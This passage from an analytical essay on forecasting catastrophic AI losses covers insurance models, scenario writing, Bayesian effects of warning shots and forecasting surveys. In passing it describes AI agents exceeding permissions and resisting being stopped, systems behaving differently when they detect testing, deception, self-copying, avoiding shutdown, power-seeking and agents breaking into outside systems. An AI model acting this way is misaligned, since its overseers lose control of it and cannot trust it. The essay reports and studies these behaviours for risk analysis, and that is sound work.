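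The value of c is also arbitrary, because a forecaster could set it at $10 billion or $10 trillion and fit the same incidents about equally well. Evidence about c has to come from how far one failure can spread. For example, Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of business deployments, so a single fault could hit thousands of firms at once. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend later than it would if every firm used a different model.

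### How insurers manage without a tail

Insurers can do business without knowing which curve is right, because they don't have to pay for the whole tail. Leaving aside any share that the customer keeps, the contracts in Xu and colleagues' model pay

min(max(S − D, 0), C),

where S is the loss, D is the part the customer pays first, and C is the policy limit. If the limit is $10 million, a $50 million loss and a trillion-dollar loss cost the insurer the same. Society has no such limit, so a price that is accurate for the insurer can reveal very little about the risk to everybody else.

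Below the limit, insurers can charge extra for the worst cases. Xu and colleagues base this charge on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In their simulations, premiums set by a simpler method without this charge covered the claims less than 5% of the time. With a large charge, premiums covered the claims about 80% of the time, but fewer customers bought insurance.

Adding customers doesn't protect an insurer from a fault in an AI model that all its customers use. Suppose such a fault occurs with probability q and raises the average claim from μ₀ to μ₁. Xu and colleagues show that the variance of the average claim cannot fall below q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)², however many customers the insurer has. As in the mixture model, claims from ordinary years provide very little information about q.

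Trout and colleagues point out that insurers have judged rare events well before. They report that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the estimate in a government report was once in 20,000, and that a later study found the insurers' figure to be of the right order of magnitude. Whether the insurers were right depends on what counts as serious. The cases of core damage that Sornette's team counted work out at one in every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years, roughly midway between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale. In any case, what the insurers predicted well was how often accidents happen, and forecasting total loss also requires knowing how bad they can get.

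Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than about $50 billion, and they look to governments to provide most of the cover above that amount. They accept that no institution can insure against extinction.

### Writing the missing disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose using written scenarios to fill the empty part of the record. They divide possible disasters into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those that, in their phrase, God alone knows. They aim to move disasters from the third group into the second, where someone can estimate their probability and cost.

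They start with a standard insurance model. N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and Z is the loss from each one, so the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

In the simplest version, disasters arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and you can't predict anything about the next one from the size of the last. If the average loss per disaster is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for losses that build up gradually, but deliberately leave these out of the scenario work. The method would therefore miss much of the loss from gradual disempowerment.

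The proposal is modelled on a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack, such as a radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta. In the AI version, one team would write a detailed story with named actors and a sequence of events, preferably including a point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. A separate group of experienced underwriters would estimate λ and ξ for that story. The organisers would add the result to the estimate for observed disasters, publish both, and commission another story.

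An invented set of three stories shows how this produces a distribution of losses:

| Scenario | Rate | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power failure | 1 in 50 years | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Collapse of a payment network | 1 in 500 years | $200 billion | $400 million |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 10,000 years | $5 trillion | $500 million |

The expected loss is $1.1 billion a year. Adding the rates from the bottom up gives the exceedance probabilities, so the yearly chance of losing at least $200 billion is about 0.21%. The rarest story contributes the most to the expected loss. If the underwriters had put the epidemic at 1 in 1,000 years instead, the expected loss would be $5.6 billion a year.

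Carpenter and colleagues claim this improves on using observed history alone. They assume that an analyst who writes no scenarios still notices each imagined risk with probability π. That analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, summed over the scenarios. If π is 30%, the analyst in the example misses $770 million of the $1.1 billion and also underestimates how much losses vary. The advantage is greatest in the early rounds, because people who don't use the method may gradually think of the same risks.

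They also expect the method to calm some fears. Because the underwriters don't write the stories, they can judge a vivid one to be extremely unlikely.

However, the claimed improvement follows largely from the assumptions. The formula compares the analyst's estimate with the scenario-based estimate, and nobody knows how close either is to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero. If the underwriters routinely overestimated λ by a factor of ten, the scenarios could make the final estimate worse. Carpenter and colleagues do consider anxious underwriters who exaggerate a disaster, and they accept that an analyst who ignored the scenario might then do better.

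The Atlanta exercise doesn't resolve this problem, because insurers estimate how much they would lose in the attack and not how likely it is. It is a precedent for estimating ξ, but λ is the number that forecasters of total loss most lack. The paper gives no estimate of λ for any AI disaster.

Very heavy tails are also a problem because the paper's formulas need losses to have a finite mean and variance. A power law with a tail as heavy as those fitted to wars has neither unless someone sets a maximum loss, which then largely determines the result. If the maximum is extinction, someone would have to put a price on humanity. Carpenter and colleagues warn against treating a single imagined disaster as an infinite loss, because it could then outweigh any benefit from AI.

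They acknowledge that real disasters may come in clusters or trigger one another, and that writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories. A misaligned AI might also choose a kind of harm nobody has written about, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret. These are serious limits, but the method makes people state what they think could happen and how often. Underwriters could also test their skill on scenarios mild enough to occur within a few years.

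### What would make the record more useful

More incidents will help forecasters estimate the risk of larger harm if harm grows continuously with the capability and use of AI. Losses of $100 million and then $1 billion would have much the same causes as today's smaller ones, and each would test the forecasters' curve at a higher severity. But if total loss would come from a different kind of system, as the two-cluster view holds, even a million incidents with weaker systems would not establish how likely it is.

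The Trout report partly supports both views. It compares AI agents to electricity, once a new hazard, which insurers learned to manage through research and safety standards. It also describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Nobody could have inferred that ability from the cost of a chatbot's mistakes.

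The most useful measurement would be the loss from each incident, grouped by the capability of the system that caused it. If the exponent fell from 2.0 to 1.8 between two generations of AI, the chance that a $50,000 incident reached a trillion dollars would rise about 29-fold. With about 160 incidents of known loss in each generation, a change of that size would just exceed the usual margin of error. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their data in a database that records estimated losses, the model involved and the cause, which could supply these figures. A stable exponent would support the continuous view within the range of the data, but a new kind of system could still break the pattern later.

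The same database would cover near misses, which are more direct evidence of whether capable systems differ in kind from weaker ones. The important details are how far an agent exceeded its permissions and whether it stopped by itself or somebody had to stop it. If more capable agents were harder to stop, that would be a warning even if losses stayed low. Tests in realistic simulations can provide similar evidence before a system is in use, if the system doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

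Gradual disempowerment might not appear in any of these figures. Xu and colleagues score every action an agent takes by how hard it would be to reverse. Companies could use the same action logs to count the irreversible decisions that agents make without human approval. That count could rise for years while recorded losses fell.

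## Whether a moderate disaster raises or lowers the chance of total loss

AI incidents are evidence about future danger, but they can also change it, because people react to them. Suppose an AI system kills a million people. The disaster shows that AI can get badly out of control, so a forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance of human extinction. It may also frighten governments and companies into making AI safer, which is a reason to lower the estimate. Writers on AI risk disagree about which effect would be larger.

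### Weighing the evidence against the response

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the world is dangerous, in which case AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction if nobody responds to warnings. Otherwise the world is mild, and AI has no chance of causing extinction. The forecaster's initial estimate of the chance of extinction is therefore 30% of 20%, or 6%.

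An AI disaster with a million deaths has a 50% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a mild one. Overall its chance is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous | disaster) = (0.3 × 0.5) / 0.22 ≈ 68%.

The chance of extinction rises to 20% of 68%, or about 13.6%. To bring it back below 6%, the response would have to cut the risk in dangerous worlds by more than 56%. A response that halved that risk would still leave the estimate at 6.8%, slightly higher than before the disaster, so a higher estimate afterward doesn't prove that the response failed.

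The 20% has no effect on how large the cut must be. The break-even cut is

1 − P(disaster) / P(disaster | dangerous),

so it depends on how much the disaster tells the forecaster about which world they live in. Someone who already thought the world was dangerous learns little from it:

| Starting chance that the world is dangerous | Extinction risk before | After a disaster, with no response | Cut needed to return to the start |
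|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.96% | 79% |
| 30% | 6% | 13.6% | 56% |
| 90% | 18% | 19.6% | 8% |

A sceptic and a pessimist can therefore expect the same response to a moderate disaster and still revise their estimates of the chance of total loss in opposite directions. If the response halved the danger, the estimate of the sceptic in the first row would rise from 0.2% to about 0.5%, while that of the pessimist in the last row would fall from 18% to about 10%.

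These figures assume that the forecaster had not expected a response. A forecaster who had expected one would have started below 6%, and a disaster would lower their estimate only if the risk after it were lower than the risk without it. In the middle row, the risk without a disaster is about 3.8%, so the response would have to cut the danger by about 72%. The example also leaves out any damage the disaster does to people's ability to respond.

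### Why a response might fall short

Carlsmith would prefer warning shots to come early, when AI systems are easier to control and researchers have longer to work out what went wrong. But if the problem is hard, even more time and attention may not solve it. He also sees reasons to expect fewer warnings as AI becomes more capable, whether or not anyone has made it safer.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot would not by itself slow a race to build AGI. A disaster would hurt the winner and the loser alike, so learning that it would be worse than expected makes winning and losing less attractive by the same amount and gives neither side a new reason to drop out.

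A warning could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's would have a 20% chance. Winning instead of its rival would lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, and that reduction matters more the worse the disaster looks. The paper makes an exception for warnings severe enough to lead to rules that make developers pay for harm, or to agreements to share the winner's profits.

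This argument depends on what people learn from the warning. If a country's own system caused the disaster, its leaders might stop believing they were the safer side and so lose one reason to race. The model also doesn't estimate how often real governments would pass the liability rules that it treats as the solution.

Events short of a disaster can also serve as warnings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, gives several examples, including an AI that slowly gathers resources and one that attempts something harmful and fails. It leaves open which warnings would matter to which decision-makers and how governments should respond. It also proposes research on controlled demonstrations convincing enough to serve as warnings. A good demonstration could provoke a response without any deaths, though sceptics might doubt that it showed what would happen outside a laboratory.

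### What would change forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people on both sides of the debate how warning shots would affect their estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

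Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% after a median of 80 hours' work, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20% after a median of 31 hours. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their estimates therefore already assumed a response that had begun without a disaster.

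The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The table gives each group's median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events (ten-minute forecast) | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
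| The same kind of event (one-hour forecast) | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

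The forecasts in the second row follow the pattern of the Bayesian example. Two deadly events would make the median sceptic 13 times as worried, because they would show that AI was more dangerous and less well controlled than the sceptics had thought. The concerned group already believed AI was dangerous, and their median forecast was lower with the deadly events than without them.

But the concerned group had said the opposite in their ten-minute forecasts. They may have given more weight to the response once they had an hour to think, or they may have been answering a more precise version of the question. With at most 11 people in each group, a few people changing their minds could also move the median a long way. The sceptics were more consistent, since their estimates rose in both versions.

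Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took account of everything an event would reveal about the world in 2030, so none of these figures measures the effect of the event itself. For example, the concerned group's estimate is 59% lower with a pause than without one, but a world whose governments could agree on a pause would probably be safer in other ways too.

Findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would do most to bring the groups together. Learning the result would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of that would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if the tests found nothing, because the sceptics gave only a 1% chance that the evaluators would find all three abilities. Some concerned participants said that a positive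 finding would also reassure them a little, since it would mean that the tests were good enough to catch the problem.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's main arguments, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics described the concerned group's case, they left out its first argument, that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive.

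### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. Only extinction is a total loss in itself, since a population could recover from the others.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
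| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Widening the set of outcomes closes much of the gap between the groups. Their forecasts differed by a factor of about 170 for existential catastrophe by 2100, but by a factor of less than five for any of these bad outcomes by the same date. Extending the period beyond 2100 then brings the totals close together, because the sceptics think most of the risk comes after that date.

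Timing affects how much good a warning could do. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. People may have centuries to learn from moderate disasters if the sceptics are right, but the first serious warning might come only a few years before the danger if the concerned group is right.

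### Building the response into the question

Questions about warning shots usually leave forecasters to guess how people would respond. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), another of the institute's studies, includes a question that states both the warning shot and the response. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about signs that would precede extinction by AI, and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree arranges several such questions by date and branches at each one according to whether the event happens. Each path ends in a revised estimate of the chance of extinction.

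Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then rated the most promising questions, though not everyone answered every one. They counted as extinction any fall in the population below 5,000 before 2100 because of AI. The superforecasters put its chance at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 16.8%. The table shows how likely each group thought an event was, and the average factor by which it would multiply their estimates:

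| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 6% | 23 | not asked | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
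| By 2030, investigators of a costly incident conclude that a leading AI system behaved deceptively | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |

The superforecasters' larger multipliers are misleading. Multiplying their 0.25% forecast for extinction by 23 gives a nearly 6% chance of extinction after a million deaths and a failed response. If that event itself had a 6% chance of happening, it would contribute about 0.35 percentage points to the total, more than the 0.25% they gave to extinction by every route. The averages are inconsistent because they combine different people's answers, and one person with an extreme view can dominate a multiplier. For the event in which AI blocks access to money or voting, one superforecaster would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10%, while the others on average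 would hardly have changed theirs.

A later survey avoided this problem by asking seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four events, with probabilities that had to add up to 100%. By then their average estimate of extinction had risen to 0.94%, because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues think that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed those two people's minds. If AI killed a million people and the response failed, and experts also judged that pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be cheap and practical to make, the average would rise to 6.2%. That is 6.6 times the original average after two developments, which is far more believable than the earlier factor of 23 after only one.

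The study had no question about what would happen if the response worked, but a play-money market based on the same questions, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, covers both cases. Traders gave a 66% chance that AI would push the population below 5,000 if an AI catastrophe was followed by an insufficient response, and 4% if the response was sufficient. Play-money prices on events this remote are no guide to the real probabilities, but they illustrate how much can depend on the response. If the estimate had been 10% before the catastrophe, then at these prices the catastrophe would raise it unless the response had at least about a 90% chance of being sufficient.

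### The responses of 2026

The summer of 2026 was a partial test of how people respond when AI causes harm. After AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, laboratories paused some of their training and technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but the US government declined to slow AI development.

Companies therefore paused valuable work over incidents far smaller than a disaster that kills a million people. But they could resume that work when they chose, and the accord did not bind them. A pause only delays the danger unless developers use the time to make their systems safer, so we can't infer from the pause alone whether the risk fell by 5% or 50%.

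The US government had acted on models' abilities alone before the summer's incidents. On 12 June, it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. In the institute's survey, which closed on 10 June, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already public.

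The same experts' median date for a harm event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is 2035 or later, so they may well expect the first restriction to come before such an event. Some forecasters doubted that governments would act so soon, partly because voluntary restraint by companies can replace government action. If they are right, the pauses and the accord could have made binding rules less likely.

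The institute's forecasts can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's estimate of a catastrophe. Its human experts answered before the incidents, and its dashboard of AI forecasts began afterward, in September. A fair comparison would need the same forecasters to answer the same question before and after the incidents.

Even a clear change would be weak evidence about larger disasters, because minor incidents are likely whether or not the world is dangerous. If the forecaster who starts at 6% gave incidents like those of 2026 a 90% chance in a dangerous world and a 70% chance in a mild one, seeing them would raise the estimate only to about 7.1%. A response that cut the danger by 16% would cancel that increase. To cancel the increase from a disaster that killed a million people, the response would have to be several times as effective.

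A disaster on that scale would put much more pressure on governments, and they might make sacrifices that they refused to make in 2026. But their task would also be harder, because pausing a training run would not stop a system that had already spread to other people's computers. They might also have little time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI began to improve itself very rapidly. It warns that new laws, institutions and physical defences could take years to put in place, so people would have to start work on them before such AI arrived. In that case, even if the disaster frightened the world into uniting, people would have to rely mostly on safeguards they had already prepared.
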